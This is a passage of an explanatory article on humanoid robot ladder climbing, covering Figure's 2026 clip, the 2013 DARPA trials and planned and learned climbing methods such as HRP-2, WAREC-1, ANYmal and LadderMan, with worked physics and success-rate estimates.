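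Using the hands for support changes the balance problem. On stairs, each foot is either on or off the ground, which gives four combinations, while four limbs on a ladder give sixteen. Many of these are unsafe, and the policy has to move through the safe ones in a workable order. Copying a recording of a human climber would help a lot, because it already contains a sensible contact sequence. Without a recording, the policy would have to find the sequence by trial and error, with a reward written for climbing.

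The simulated hands have to be realistic as well. For walking, an engineer can model each hand as a lump of the right weight, without fingers. On a ladder, the fingers have to close around the rung, so the simulation needs roughly the right friction and motor strength. If the simulated fingers are too strong, the policy may learn to hang from one hand in a way the real hand can't manage. An engineer could avoid some of this problem by closing the fingers with a simple fixed command and letting the policy control only the arms, which would probably be good enough for round rungs of a familiar size.

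These problems can be solved. Zhao and colleagues solved enough of them with LadderMan to get a small humanoid up real ladders, and published how they did it. Figure's ladder clip came 94 days after its stair result, which seems enough time for a company with a working simulator, a visual controller and a large collection of human movement data. But the climb would have required new work on the hands at least, and Figure hasn't described any.

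### Looking for a later explanation

Figure doesn't appear to have filled the gap that humanoid.guide pointed out in August by saying which control software ran in the clip.

Figure released Helix 2.5 on 17 September. Adcock presented it as a test of whether a humanoid could start work in a home it had never seen, and he didn't mention ladders in his posts. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes three tasks, which were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. It also reports that Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned from Figure's own collection of human behaviour before training on the chores.

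Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot was running an early version of Helix 2.5 in August, though it could have been, since Helix 2.5 came out less than seven weeks after the ladder video. The new training mainly concerns how well the robot applies household skills in an unfamiliar home, which has little to do with holding on to a rung.

### The jump into molten steel

A more useful comparison is Figure's publicity film of its Figure 02 robots jumping into molten steel. The company announced on 30 September that it had retired the robots this way. Figure says in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it wanted to protect the design of its motors and other parts, and that taking the robots apart would have occupied its engineers for too long. No foundry it contacted in the United States or Mexico would let robots with lithium-ion batteries near its equipment, so the company shipped them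 to one in Imatra, Finland.

The engineers recorded or obtained stunt artists' movements and used them as a reference for training, in simulation, what Figure calls a new AI model. Robots practised by jumping onto large airbags from the second floor of a building at Figure's San Jose campus. The team had never visited the foundry before and had 24 hours and six melts there. Each melt gave the team about 20 minutes before a crust formed on the steel. Figure says the policies kept running in heat and electromagnetic fields that made cameras and other electronics fail.

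华尔街见闻's *人形机器人Figure 02退役记* describes the film. Several robots look over the edge at the steel, back away, take a run-up and leap into it in various poses. One is instead lowered in on a chain while giving a thumbs-up, in imitation of the ending of *Terminator 2*.

Figure says that the robots jumped autonomously, after engineers had prepared them for this one stunt and practised it on real hardware. Only the foundry was new to the robots. Figure doesn't say how many robots jumped, whether any missed, or how many takes on the airbags went wrong.

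A team could prepare a ladder climb in much the same way. It would record a person climbing, build a similar ladder in simulation, train a policy to follow the recording, and practise with a safety line instead of an airbag. The climb could be fully autonomous even if the robot couldn't climb a ladder of a different shape, or do anything else while running that policy.

The comparison has limits, because a jump is short and leaves a lot of room for error. A robot falls 4 m in about 0.9 seconds, so if it leaves the edge at 2 m/s, a 10% speed error moves its landing point by 18 cm. A bucket holding the furnace's full 75 tons would be over 2 m across if it were about as wide as deep, so the robot would still land in the steel. On a ladder, the same error would make it miss the rung. The robot also doesn't have to land on its feet or do anything afterwards, while a climb requires a long series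 of accurate contacts, each depending on the ones before it.

The jump shows that Figure will train a policy for a single unusual movement when it wants a film, and that it can get such a policy to work on real robots. It doesn't show that the ladder policy was of this kind. The two projects used different robots, and the company may also have had different aims, since climbing ladders has some commercial value and jumping into a furnace has no obvious commercial use.

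### What may have run on the ladder

Three arrangements seem plausible, and Figure has described something close to each of them.

| What controlled the climb | Closest published example | What the ladder would have required |
|---|---|---|
| The general System 0, with ladders added to its training | Climbing stairs, April 2026 | Simulated ladders, realistic hands and probably recordings of people climbing |
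| A separate policy for ladders | Jumping into molten steel, September 2026 | A climbing recording or reward, and a switch from the walking controller |
| System 1 choosing the holds while System 0 kept the robot balanced | Emptying the dishwasher, January 2026 | Demonstrations of climbing from which System 1 could learn |

The dishwasher arrangement looks the least likely, because safe demonstrations of climbing are hard to collect. There is little evidence to decide between the other two. A separate policy is the easier way to get a first success, since engineers can teach the robot ladders without risking making it worse at stairs. But according to TechRepublic, Figure said the robot used Helix, which includes System 0. Figure's account of the furnace jump mentioned a new AI model without calling it Helix. If Figure uses the name consistently, its use for the ladder climb slightly favours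 the general controller. However, companies aren't always careful with product names, and Figure might also use the name Helix for a ladder-only version of System 0.

All three would fit Adcock's description of the climb as fully autonomous. If the climb used a separate policy, someone might have pressed a button to start that policy once the robot was standing at the ladder. That person would have started the climb without controlling it, as long as they then left the robot alone.

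With a general controller, the robot should be able to walk across a room, climb the ladder, step off at the top and walk away without stopping to change modes. It should also be able to handle stairs and a ladder in the same run. A policy made for one ladder would more likely need the robot to start from a fixed position at the foot and finish in another near the top. A smooth run wouldn't be conclusive, because engineers can hide a change of policy by making the end of one movement match the start of the next. Figure could show more directly which kind of controller it used by publishing which network ran, which ladders it had trained on, and whether the robot can still climb stairs with the same weights.

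## The judged ladder event at the 2013 DARPA trials

Humanoids have climbed ladders in front of outside judges at least once, at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials on 20 and 21 December 2013. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, develops new technology for the US military. It set up eight tasks, including climbing an industrial ladder, at a motor-racing track in Homestead, Florida, and 16 teams entered robots.

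The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 prompted the competition. According to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013), radiation kept people from entering the plant to turn a valve that could have vented hydrogen, and the hydrogen later exploded. DARPA wanted robots that could do this kind of work. In the other seven tasks, the robots had to drive a vehicle and get out of it, cross rough ground, clear debris from a doorway, open doors, cut through a wall, connect a fire hose and close valves.

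### Rules and scoring

Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, who competed as Team MIT, report in *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning* that the ladder was 10 feet (about 3 m) long and inclined at 60°. That is less steep than any of the real ladders Zhao and colleagues used for LadderMan. With the posture assumed in the earlier calculation, a 60 kg robot standing still and facing such a ladder would lean on it with a force of about 115 N. Its hands would mostly have to keep it from slipping or toppling sideways.

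Each team had one 30-minute session at the ladder. *Human-Robot Teaming for Rescue Missions* (Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues, 2014), written by members of Team ViGIR, which competed in the trials, describes the scoring. A robot earned one point when all its points of contact were above the first step, a second when they were above the fourth, and a third when they were above the landing at the top. A team that earned all three without an intervention received a fourth point. In an intervention, the team reset a stuck or fallen robot at the start of its current stage and lost at least five minutes, but could try again in the time left.

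The scale is coarse, so a robot that fell from just below the landing would score the same as one that stopped on the fifth step.

The operators worked out of sight of the robots and received only data from the robots' own sensors. DARPA also restricted the connection. Kohlbrecher and colleagues report that it alternated every minute between 1,000,000 bits per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds and 100,000 bits per second with a delay of 500 milliseconds. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, so it would take about 7 seconds to send at the faster rate and 74 seconds at the slower one. Teams compressed their images heavily, but the operators still had to work from small or infrequent pictures.

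### The ladder results

DARPA (2013) named Schaft, a Tokyo company that Google had recently bought, the winner of the ladder task on points and speed. But Luo, Zhang and Hauser, who belonged to a rival team, report in *DRC-Hubo* that Schaft's robot climbed a specially modified ladder with the rails removed. Handrails help a robot that can grip them but obstruct one with wide shoulders, so it is hard to tell which ladder was easier.

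Luo and colleagues' team, DRC-Hubo, was led by Drexel University and named after its robot. It came third in the ladder task. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, came second with the same type of robot.

| Team | What happened on the ladder | Ladder points (of 4) | All eight tasks (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaft | Reached the top; ladder had no rails | 4 | 27 |
| KAIST | Reached the top; ladder had rails | 4 | 8 |
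| DRC-Hubo | Climbed eight of nine rungs, then fell | 2, going by the rules | 3 |
| MIT | Climbed to the second step, then slipped and fell | 1 | 16 |
| ViGIR | Got onto the first step, then fell on a second try | 1 | 8 |

The other eleven teams did worse on the ladder than DRC-Hubo, so only two of the 16 entrants reached the top. Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2013) lists their total scores across all eight tasks: IHMC Robotics 20, Tartan Rescue 18, RoboSimian 14, TRACLabs and WRECS 11 each, Trooper 9, THOR 8, HKU 3, and Chiron, NASA's Valkyrie and Mojovation 0 each.

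MIT and ViGIR both used Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid from Boston Dynamics that weighed about 150 kg. Both teams replaced its hands with hooks for the climb, as the rules allowed. ViGIR's robot hooked itself to the fourth step and bent its legs until its knees rested on the first. All its points of contact were then above the first step, which earned the point without the robot taking a step. On the next try, the operators commanded an ordinary walking step with a set height, and the robot fell as it moved its weight to the upper foot.

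MIT's robot slipped sideways on its second step. Fallon and colleagues attribute the slip to the step's low surface friction, which a laboratory ladder might not reproduce. Wind also repeatedly disturbed the robot's motion sensor while the team was starting it up for the climb.

The totals suggest that a robot's ladder climbing is a poor guide to its other abilities. KAIST earned half of its points on the ladder and came joint ninth overall, while MIT came fourth with a single ladder point. A team can put its effort into one task, and ladders seem to suit some body designs much better than others. We therefore can't infer much about Figure 03's climbing from its household work, or about its household work from its climbing.

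### How DRC-Hubo fell

DRC-Hubo's climb began well. The planner described in *Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot* computed whole-body movements from a model of the ladder, and people watched the result of each movement before the robot began the next.

After eight rungs, the robot reached for another handhold and missed it. The operators had only limited video and couldn't see that the hand was empty, so they told the robot to proceed. The next planned movement depended on that handhold, and the robot fell.

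KAIST's team used the same strategy and climbed the whole ladder. Luo and colleagues date the fall to 21 December and KAIST's climb to the following day, but the trials ended on the 21st, so the fall probably happened on the 20th.

In a rehearsal before the trials, DRC-Hubo had also made an error on the ladder. The operators noticed it and corrected it, which took about 14 seconds of the published video, and the robot completed the climb. At the trials, they couldn't see the error and so didn't correct it.

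This is a weakness of supervised autonomy in general. A person who approves each movement can catch an error only if they have enough information to see it. If the picture is poor enough, they are guessing that the last movement went as planned. The operators could perhaps have waited for a clearer view, since the connection ran ten times faster every other minute, but that would have helped only if a camera was pointing at the hand and enough time was left in the session.

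The robot may have been in a better position to notice. When the arm pulls on the hand, it meets resistance only if the hand has closed on a rung or rail. A robot could pull lightly on each new hold and wait to lift another limb until it measured some resistance. This needs a force sensor in the wrist or a decent estimate of the torque in the arm, but no video or operator. A fully autonomous robot has to do some check of this kind because no operator will catch the error.

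Human correction can also make a robot look much more reliable than it is if only completed climbs are counted. At the 99% success rate per movement assumed earlier, a robot would climb nine rungs unaided about 70% of the time. If an operator caught and fixed nine out of ten misses, the completion rate would rise to about 96%.

### How much the people did

DARPA hoped the poor connection would push teams away from teleoperation and toward what it calls "supervised" or "task-level" autonomy. In this approach, a person gives a command such as "Open the door" and the robot works out the sensing and movements itself.

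MIT and ViGIR mostly operated their robots at a level between task-level autonomy and teleoperation. ViGIR's operators usually chose a goal, the robot planned a movement, and it moved only after they gave permission. Kohlbrecher and colleagues write that their robot was never fully autonomous. Whenever MIT's robot used several limbs for support, the operator supplied the points at which it made and broke contact. On a ladder, a person therefore decided much of the contact sequence.

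Fallon and colleagues doubt that the restricted connection encouraged much autonomy. It limited the sensor data coming back from the robot, but commands use so little data that operators could send as many as they liked. A half-second delay also mattered little, because operators spent far longer studying the scene and checking a plan. In the wall-cutting task, MIT's robot was moving for only about a third of the time, including walking. Fallon and colleagues suggest that delays of 3 to 10 seconds and a limit on the number of commands would have worked better.

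Gill Pratt, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that robots in the top half of the field made substantial progress even during the minutes when the connection was slow. That is compatible with MIT's explanation, because a robot can carry out an approved plan during those minutes.

Atlas also received its power and cooling water through a cable, and MIT and ViGIR ran their main software on separate computers connected to the robot by a fibre-optic line. According to Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*, tethers caught robots when they fell. If Figure 03 climbed on battery power, using its own onboard computers and without a person approving each movement, its climb was harder in those respects than the 2013 climbs, regardless of the ladder's height.

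### A public attempt and a chosen clip

Unlike Figure's video, the trials had a date and rules that DARPA published in advance, outside officials who scored the climbs, and failures that were as public as the successes. A video of DRC-Hubo's climb that ended at the eighth rung would have looked impressive, but it would have left out what went wrong afterward.

KAIST succeeded in its only session, and there were no unpublished takes from the event. This is close to the single pre-announced attempt considered earlier. But picking out KAIST because it succeeded brings back some of the selection problem. If each of 16 robots had only a one-in-eight chance of reaching the top, at least one would reach it 88% of the time. Unlike with the August clip, anyone can see all 16 results and allow for this.

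The results can't establish a success rate for any of the robots. The two Hubo teams come closest to a repeated trial, because they used the same type of robot and the same strategy. Even if their runs count as two attempts by one robot, one success in two is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 99% at 95% confidence. The teams also had different operators, and KAIST may have learned from watching the fall.

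The test also differed slightly between teams, because Schaft had a modified ladder. DARPA fixed the height and angle in advance, so teams could build a copy and practise on it, as Luo and colleagues' team did on a similar one. Success showed that a robot and its operators could repeat a rehearsed climb outdoors, on a set date and under time pressure, but not that they could manage a ladder they hadn't prepared for. KAIST's climb still matters to any claim that Figure's was the first, because KAIST's humanoid reached the top of a ladder more than twelve years earlier.

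The 2013 event awarded points for climbing without a reset, but its scoring didn't distinguish a robot that chose its own holds from one whose operator approved every movement. That distinction matters more than the height reached when judging a claim of full autonomy, so a modern version of the event could record how often a person intervened and what they could see at the time.

### The 2015 finals

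DARPA left the ladder out of the finals, held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. The Robot Report's list of tasks ends with a flight of stairs. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* notes that ladder climbing was in the original plan and calls it perhaps the competition's most technically challenging task.

KAIST won the finals and the $2 million first prize with an updated DRC-Hubo, which completed all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The robot had clearly improved a lot since scoring 8 of 32 points in Florida, but there was no second ladder score from which to judge whether it had become better at climbing.

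## Experiments with planned climbing, 2008 to 2021

The two Hubo robots at the DARPA trials followed movements that software had computed from a model of the ladder. Other laboratories used the same method, planned multi-contact climbing, before and after the contest, mostly on vertical ladders. *Multi-contact vertical ladder climbing with an HRP-2 humanoid* (Vaillant, Kheddar and colleagues, 2016) describes the method in detail and treats the contest's 60° ladder as closer to a staircase.

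Unlike a learned policy, which improves with practice, a planner relies on engineers to write down the conditions for a safe climb, then searches for movements that meet them.

### From a ladder model to a movement

The engineers first measure the ladder and enter the positions and sizes of its rungs and rails into the software. They also enter a model of the robot, including its shape, mass, joint ranges and motor limits.

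The software then chooses a sequence of contacts. Vaillant and colleagues' planner did this by building a tree of possibilities, adding or removing one contact at a time. Without guidance it was slow and sometimes produced strange ways of climbing, so the team steered it towards a common order such as left hand, right foot, right hand, left foot. A person could also choose the contacts in simulation.

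For each set of contacts, the planner looks for a posture that the robot could hold without moving. It has to find joint angles q and contact forces f that meet several conditions at once. In simplified notation they are:

- The hand or foot is on its rung: p(q) = p_rung
- Each joint stays within its range: q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max
- The contact forces and the weight cancel out, and so do their turning effects: Σf + W = 0 and Σ(r × f) + r_W × W = 0
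- No motor exceeds its torque limit: |τ(q, f)| ≤ τ_max
- No contact slips: f_t ≤ μ·f_n
- Nothing comes too close to anything it shouldn't touch: d(q) ≥ d_min

Here p is the position of the hand or foot, r is the point where each force acts, and r_W is the position of the centre of mass. The force f_n presses two surfaces together, f_t acts along them, and μ is the friction coefficient.

If the 60 kg robot from the earlier calculation is on a vertical ladder with its centre of mass 25 cm behind its feet, and the planner moves the left hand to the next rung, the right hand has to supply the whole pull of about 123 N. With the right elbow 25 cm below the hand, this pull puts a torque of about 31 N·m on the elbow. The feet push forwards with the same force while carrying the robot's weight of 590 N, so the friction coefficient at the feet has to be at least 123/590, or 0.21.

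For example, if the robot's knee is only 1 cm from a rung and the engineers have set a minimum of 3 cm, the planner rejects the posture and tries again with the body 7 cm further out.

| Condition | Limit | First posture | Second posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between knee and rung | At least 3 cm | 1 cm (fails) | 8 cm |
| Torque on right elbow | At most 40 N·m | 31 N·m | 39 N·m |
| Friction coefficient needed at the feet | At most 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
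| Distance from left shoulder to next rung | At most 55 cm | 46 cm | 51 cm |

These limits are illustrative. The second posture passes, but relieving the knee brings the elbow close to its limit. An extra 2 kg at the centre of mass would put the elbow over that limit, and the planner would have to find another posture or rung.

Vaillant and colleagues' software could solve a plan with eight sets of contacts in about a second. It treated the sets as one problem to reduce the load on the grippers over the whole climb.

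Such a plan is a series of still postures, so the robot also needs software to move it from one to the next. HRP-2's controller calculated new joint accelerations within a 5-millisecond cycle, again keeping within torque and joint limits and avoiding collisions. A separate grasping routine moved the hand to a point near the rung, brought it closer, pushed until the contact force passed a threshold, closed the hand, and then pulled it back against the rung.

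The measured ladder never matches the real one exactly. If a stiff arm aims for a point 1 cm beyond the rung's surface, it presses hard against the rung as it tries to get there. The arm behaves roughly like a spring:

F = k·x

where k is its stiffness and x is the error in position. With a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, an error of 1 cm produces a force of 200 N. At 2,000 N/m, it produces only 20 N. The drawback is that the softer arm gives way by 5 cm under a load of 100 N, compared with 5 mm for the stiff one.

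In *Motion planning and control of ladder climbing on DRC-Hubo* (2014), Zhang, Luo and colleagues made the robot's arm joints compliant in this way to absorb errors in calibration, modelling and control. But compliance in the wrong place can make a robot unstable. HRP-2 has flexible shock absorbers in its ankles, and at first it fell sideways or backwards as soon as it moved an arm. Vaillant and colleagues had to use the robot's motion sensor to estimate how far the ankles were bending, and then correct its posture.

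### The robots

Ladder-climbing machines predate these experiments. *Development of Ladder Climbing Robot LCR-1* (Iida, Hozumi and Nakayama, 1989) described a Toshiba robot for nuclear plants that held the rungs with four grippers. It was built specifically for climbing and didn't resemble a person.

Sun (2018), in *The Motion Generation of Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing Capable of Recognizing Rungs*, considers Gorilla-III the first influential robot to climb roughly as a human does. Yoneda and colleagues presented its ladder climbing in 2008. The robot was 1 m tall, weighed 22 kg and could also swing by its arms. It climbed a vertical ladder using three gaits, two of which moved two limbs at once, and reached 50 mm per second. It used the voltage of its joint motors to detect whether it had a grip, and could make a recovery movement after a failed grasp. According to Sun, this dealt with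 only one of three common kinds of failure. In 2009, Lu, Aoyama and colleagues wrote in *Vertical ladder climbing motion of pace gait with body motion control* that the earlier climbing motion had not been stable.

Honda had a humanoid climbing a vertical ladder by 2015. In *Honda Using Experimental New ASIMO for Disaster Response Research*, Ackerman and Guizzo describe an unnamed robot that climbed fairly briskly and could move between the ladder and a narrow catwalk in both directions. Its software continuously estimated the robot's posture and adjusted the next contact positions to make up for slips and other errors.

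*Development of experimental legged robot for inspection and disaster response in plants* (Yoshiike, Kuroda and colleagues, 2017) presented the company's next model, E2-DR. The robot is a little over 1.65 m tall, weighs 85 kg and has a 90-minute battery, according to Design World's *Honda's disaster relief robot may be a future lifesaver*. Honda made its body 25 cm thick so that it could get through 30 cm gaps. IEEE Transmitter (2017) lists laser rangefinders and several cameras in the head. Sun confirms that E2-DR climbed a ladder but notes that Honda released few details of the algorithms, so it's unclear whether those cameras guided its hands to the rungs or how much of the climb an operator controlled.

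*Planning and control of stable ladder climbing motion for the four-limbed Robot* (Sun, Takanishi and colleagues, 2017) describes ladder climbing by WAREC-1, a robot from Waseda University in Tokyo that is 1.69 m tall and weighs 155 kg. It has four identical limbs, each with seven joints and a hook at the end, and any of them can serve as an arm or a leg.

| Robot | Ladder and result | Speed | What people did |
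|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla-III, 2008 | Climbed a vertical ladder in three gaits | Up to 50 mm per second | Sun mentions no operator |
| DRC-Hubo, 2014 | Got on, climbed and got off an industrial ladder similar to DARPA's | Not stated | Supplied the ladder model; corrected an error in one rehearsal |
| HRP-2, 2016 | Left the floor and returned on a vertical ladder; went one stage higher with help | Not stated | No intervention in the shorter climb; two interventions in the longer one |
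| E2-DR, 2017 | Climbed a ladder | 10 seconds per rung for a Honda robot in 2016 | Not described |
| WAREC-1, 2017 to 2021 | Climbed a vertical ladder, including one with a raised or tilted rung | 3.5 to 12.5 mm per second in tests with rung sensing | Entered commands and checked some movements |

DRC-Hubo, HRP-2 and E2-DR are ordinary humanoids. Gorilla-III was a small gorilla-like robot, and WAREC-1 is the size of a person, but its hands and feet are the same. WAREC-1 also has hooks, which avoid much of the difficulty of gripping. A successful climb by WAREC-1 is therefore less relevant to Figure 03 than one by HRP-2.

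### HRP-2's grip on the rungs

Vaillant and colleagues wanted to see how far they could get with HRP-2 by changing only its software. They later judged this approach unreasonable because the grippers caused so much trouble. A closed gripper left a large gap around the rung or rail, so the robot could turn in its grip, and a hard enough pull forced the fingers open.

The team first had HRP-2 hold the side rails just above the rungs, so that its grippers couldn't slide down. The robot replayed joint movements from a simulation without adjusting them. A person stood behind it and lightly pushed the grippers back into place when they drifted. It climbed four rungs, the most it could before its head reached the roof. With all four limbs in place, it could lift its body without noticeable problems, but once one gripper let go, the other couldn't keep hold of its rail.

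The engineers switched from the rails to the rungs, which were thicker and harder to pull out of the grippers. They also made the gripper motors respond more strongly and let the robot adjust its movements using its sensors. HRP-2 gripped the fifth rung with its left hand and the sixth with its right. It then put its left foot on the first rung, lifted itself off the floor and put its right foot on the second. It came back down by following the plan in reverse.

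The robot did this repeatedly and fully autonomously, but the climbs were short and required a lot of preparation. The team knew the ladder's dimensions, had computed the starting posture and had attached safety ropes. They don't report how many attempts they made.

The robot needed human help twice to climb one stage higher. Its left hand could barely reach the seventh rung, because its right knee was already touching the third rung and its body could go no further. The software didn't detect a proper contact, so someone closed the gripper with a keyboard command. Another person held the gripper shut by hand as the robot lifted itself and moved its left foot to the third rung.

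An infrared camera showed that the wrist and ankle motors were working hardest. Vaillant and colleagues concluded that HRP-2 was strong enough for vertical ladders but needed better grippers and slightly longer limbs. After their trials, it is fairly unsurprising that a modern electric humanoid can lift itself up a ladder. How reliably it can do so depends a good deal on its hands, which is one reason data on Figure 03's grip would be useful.

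DRC-Hubo's laboratory climb went further because it included getting on and off the ladder. *Robust ladder-climbing with a humanoid robot* describes the robot's planning and control as autonomous. Operators didn't have to steer each limb, but they stepped in to correct an error during the rehearsal before the contest.

### Why the climbs were slow

WAREC-1 took 76 seconds to climb one rung in a test with rung sensing, not counting pauses for the operator. That is about 3.5 mm per second, or 14 minutes for a 3 m ladder. Gorilla-III would cover the same distance in one minute at its top speed. Honda's 2016 robot would need about two minutes if the rungs were 25 cm apart.

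Planned climbing is slow partly because slow movements are easier to plan. Zhang and colleagues' planner produced quasi-static movements, which are slow enough that the software can ignore the forces needed to speed up and slow down the body. A robot that stops halfway through such a movement should still be balanced. A faster climber has to plan for its momentum too, so a small delay or a late grip matters more.

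Vaillant and colleagues also considered adding software that would look further ahead and start preparing for the next movement. They found it brought little benefit because HRP-2 spent so long making and releasing contacts carefully, and moved each limb slowly for safety.

Moving one limb at a time adds to this. Sun counts four or five steps per rung for WAREC-1 when it keeps at least three limbs on the ladder, but only one when it moves the hand and foot on one side together. The robot then has just two supports, and its body can rotate around one of them if the other carries too little of the load.

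Sun's team measured the force on each limb and had the robot push down with whichever support was carrying too little. To test this force control, they deliberately started with one supporting hand off its rung. WAREC-1 completed the climb with the control on, but rotated and failed after about eight seconds with it off. The two-limb gait therefore needed force feedback under those conditions, though a team wouldn't normally begin a climb with one support carrying nothing.

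In a test with a tilted rung, the two-limb gait raised the speed to 12.5 mm per second, a large improvement, but at that speed a 3 m ladder would still take four minutes. Sun's software also planned each hook's path separately from its timing, so engineers could change the speed of a movement without changing the route that kept the hook clear of the rungs.

Waseda University's *Disaster-response robot climbing ladders to your rescue* (2016) announced that WAREC-1's predecessor was 12 times faster than before. But *Limb Stiffness Improvement of the Robot WAREC-1R* (Sun, Ito and colleagues, 2022) still described human-sized robots as struggling to climb faster because of their size and weight.

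### Dependence on a known ladder

A plan for one ladder may not work on another. If the rungs are 30 cm apart instead of 25 cm, the fourth rung above the starting rung is 20 cm higher than planned. Compliant arms can absorb a small error, but not one of that size.

DRC-Hubo's planner accepted different ladder models and generated climbs for a wide range of ladders in simulation. In principle, engineers could measure a new ladder and use the same software to plan both the contact sequence and the postures.

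A plan that satisfied the conditions could still fail when a controller executed it, as Vaillant and colleagues found even in simulation. In one test, their planner used a model accurate to 1 mm to take HRP-2 up a ladder, across to some scaffolding and through a narrow passage. But the controller couldn't reproduce every plan the software generated, and the move to the scaffolding took longer to plan than the rest.

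On the real robot, a knee cover once caught on a rung as the left leg moved from the floor to the ladder. The motors kept pushing until the excess torque switched them off. The software's collision limits could protect the robot only if its real position was close enough to the modelled one. Vaillant and colleagues suggested redesigning the cover and monitoring the whole movement for unexpected errors, instead of mainly watching for contact at the planned holds.

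### Did planned climbing leave out perception?

Zhao and colleagues write that earlier climbing systems largely worked without perception in the control loop, meaning the robots didn't observe the ladder during the climb and adjust their movements to it. This fairly describes HRP-2, which used force and motion sensing. Vaillant and colleagues left visual guidance for later. DRC-Hubo's compliant arms could absorb a small error without measuring where the rung was. Luo and colleagues' project included separate work on finding the surfaces of climbable structures in 3D scans, but their planner took a ladder model as input.

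WAREC-1 is the clearest exception. *Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing with Rung Recognition for a Four-limbed Robot* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) reports that it climbed an irregular ladder with a higher or inclined rung. Sun's earlier thesis explains how this kind of rung recognition works.

Each hook carries two small proximity sensors, which use reflected light to measure distances of up to 15 cm. The limb stops above the place where it expects to find the rung and moves forwards across it. The distance reading falls as a sensor approaches the rung and rises again after it has passed, so the shortest reading gives the rung's position. If the two sensors' shortest readings are l₁ and l₂, and the sensors are a distance s apart, the tilt of the rung relative to the hook is:

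tilt = arcsin((l₁ − l₂) / s)

For sensors 10 cm apart, a difference of 9 mm would mean a tilt of about 5°. The robot uses the calculated tilt to turn the hook and choose a new place to lower it.

Sun's team tested this by fixing wooden attachments to the ladder. The first raised a rung by 37 mm and shifted it horizontally by 23 mm, and WAREC-1 found the new position and kept climbing. The second tilted the rung by 5° and raised it by 64 mm at one hand and 48 mm at the other. The sensors measured a tilt of 5° at the left hand and 4.2° at the right. In a simulation with the same irregular rung, the robot fell without the sensors and climbed successfully with them.

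In these tests, perception changed the robot's movements during the climb. Zhao and colleagues' criticism is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every earlier system, though their word "largely" allows for exceptions. The rest of their criticism is better supported, because adding perception made an already slow method slower. Finding and correcting the rung's position took 36 of the 76 seconds WAREC-1 needed for one rung.

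The sensors also detected only the nearest rung and couldn't recognise the side rails. A scan had to start 5 to 15 cm above the rung, so the robot already needed a rough idea of where the rung was. Sun based the size of the changes on a Japanese industrial standard that allows rung spacings from 225 to 300 mm. Coping with one altered rung in that range is useful, especially on a damaged ladder, but it's much easier than walking up to an unfamiliar ladder and working out how to climb it.

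Sun also counted how often the hooks caught the rungs of an ordinary ladder, which were 25 cm apart. They succeeded in 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. Nine of the successes required retries because the wireless link to the sensors failed in a room with more than 50 spectators carrying phones. Three of the five failures were collisions with rungs, and Sun attributes the other two to human error.

With this many attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 94% to 99%. Sun's count is much stronger evidence than a single video, but it covers only single grasps, so it doesn't show how often the robot would complete a long climb. If WAREC-1 moved four limbs for each rung and each grasp had a 97.5% chance of success, it would have about a 36% chance of climbing ten rungs without a failed grasp. A failed grasp needn't cause a fall, because the other three limbs may still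 be holding on. The count also doesn't show how well the hooks would catch rungs on unfamiliar ladders.

The robot's autonomy was supervised. If the two sensors on a hook disagreed by too much, the software displayed a warning and prompted the operator for permission to continue. In the test with the raised rung, the robot found the rung and worked out the movement itself, but it waited 17 seconds in total while someone confirmed results and entered commands. Sun lists autonomous ladder climbing as future work, using depth cameras that could recognise the whole ladder before the robot started climbing.

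## Experiments with learned climbing, 2024 to 2026

WAREC-1 took 36 seconds to find and correct for one displaced rung. With a learned policy, most of the computation happens before the climb, during training on many simulated ladders. On the real ladder, the policy can convert each new sensor reading into joint targets within about a fiftieth of a second. But it doesn't produce a plan that engineers can check beforehand for torque, friction and collisions, so a count of attempts on real ladders is even more important than it is for planned climbing.

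### The four-legged precursor

Vogel and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learned climb could be much faster. Their ANYmal, a four-legged robot for industrial inspection, climbed at 0.44 m per second, about 35 times as fast as WAREC-1's quickest gait in the tests with rung sensing. At that speed, it would climb a 3 m ladder in about seven seconds. Hooks on its feet held the rungs, so no gripper had to close.

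The team trained the robot in two stages. A "teacher" policy learned to climb using exact information from the simulator, and a "student" policy then learned to do the same with only the information a real robot would have. The success rate was 96% in simulation. On real ladders, the robot succeeded in all four attempts at 70°, all four at 80° and two of three at 90°, for a total of ten out of eleven, which the team reports as 90%.

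These are still among the few counted attempts by a learned policy on a vertical ladder, but three attempts are too few to show whether the vertical ladder was harder. The robot didn't have to find the ladder, because motion capture gave its position and the team had measured the rungs. The study showed that reinforcement learning could produce the movements, but not whether a robot could make them using its own cameras, or with two arms and two legs.

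### One recorded climb for many ladders

In June 2026, about two months before Figure's clip, Zhao and colleagues published LadderMan, a system that climbs ladders using a depth camera on the robot. The team came from Amazon's robotics group and four American universities. They used an unmodified Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 m tall.

The human data consisted of a single climb up a ladder inclined at 65.5°, with rungs 24.8 cm apart. A motion-capture system recorded the movement, and someone then manually marked when each hand and foot was touching the ladder.

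An exact copy of that movement would miss the rungs of a ladder with different spacing. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewarded the simulated robot for roughly matching the person's movement while placing its hands and feet on the new ladder's rungs. They trained a separate policy, which they call an expert, for each of several ladder shapes.

The part of the reward for copying the person has much the same form as the copying reward given earlier:

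r = ω·exp(−E/τ)

Here E is the difference between the robot's movement and the person's, ω is the term's maximum reward, and τ sets how quickly the reward falls as E grows. For leg pose, ω is 2 and τ is 0.5, while for the upper body both are 1. An error of 0.25 leaves the legs with 61% of their maximum reward and the upper body with 78%, so training penalizes leg errors more heavily.

The part for contacts is

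r = ω·c·exp(−d/τ) + (1 − c)

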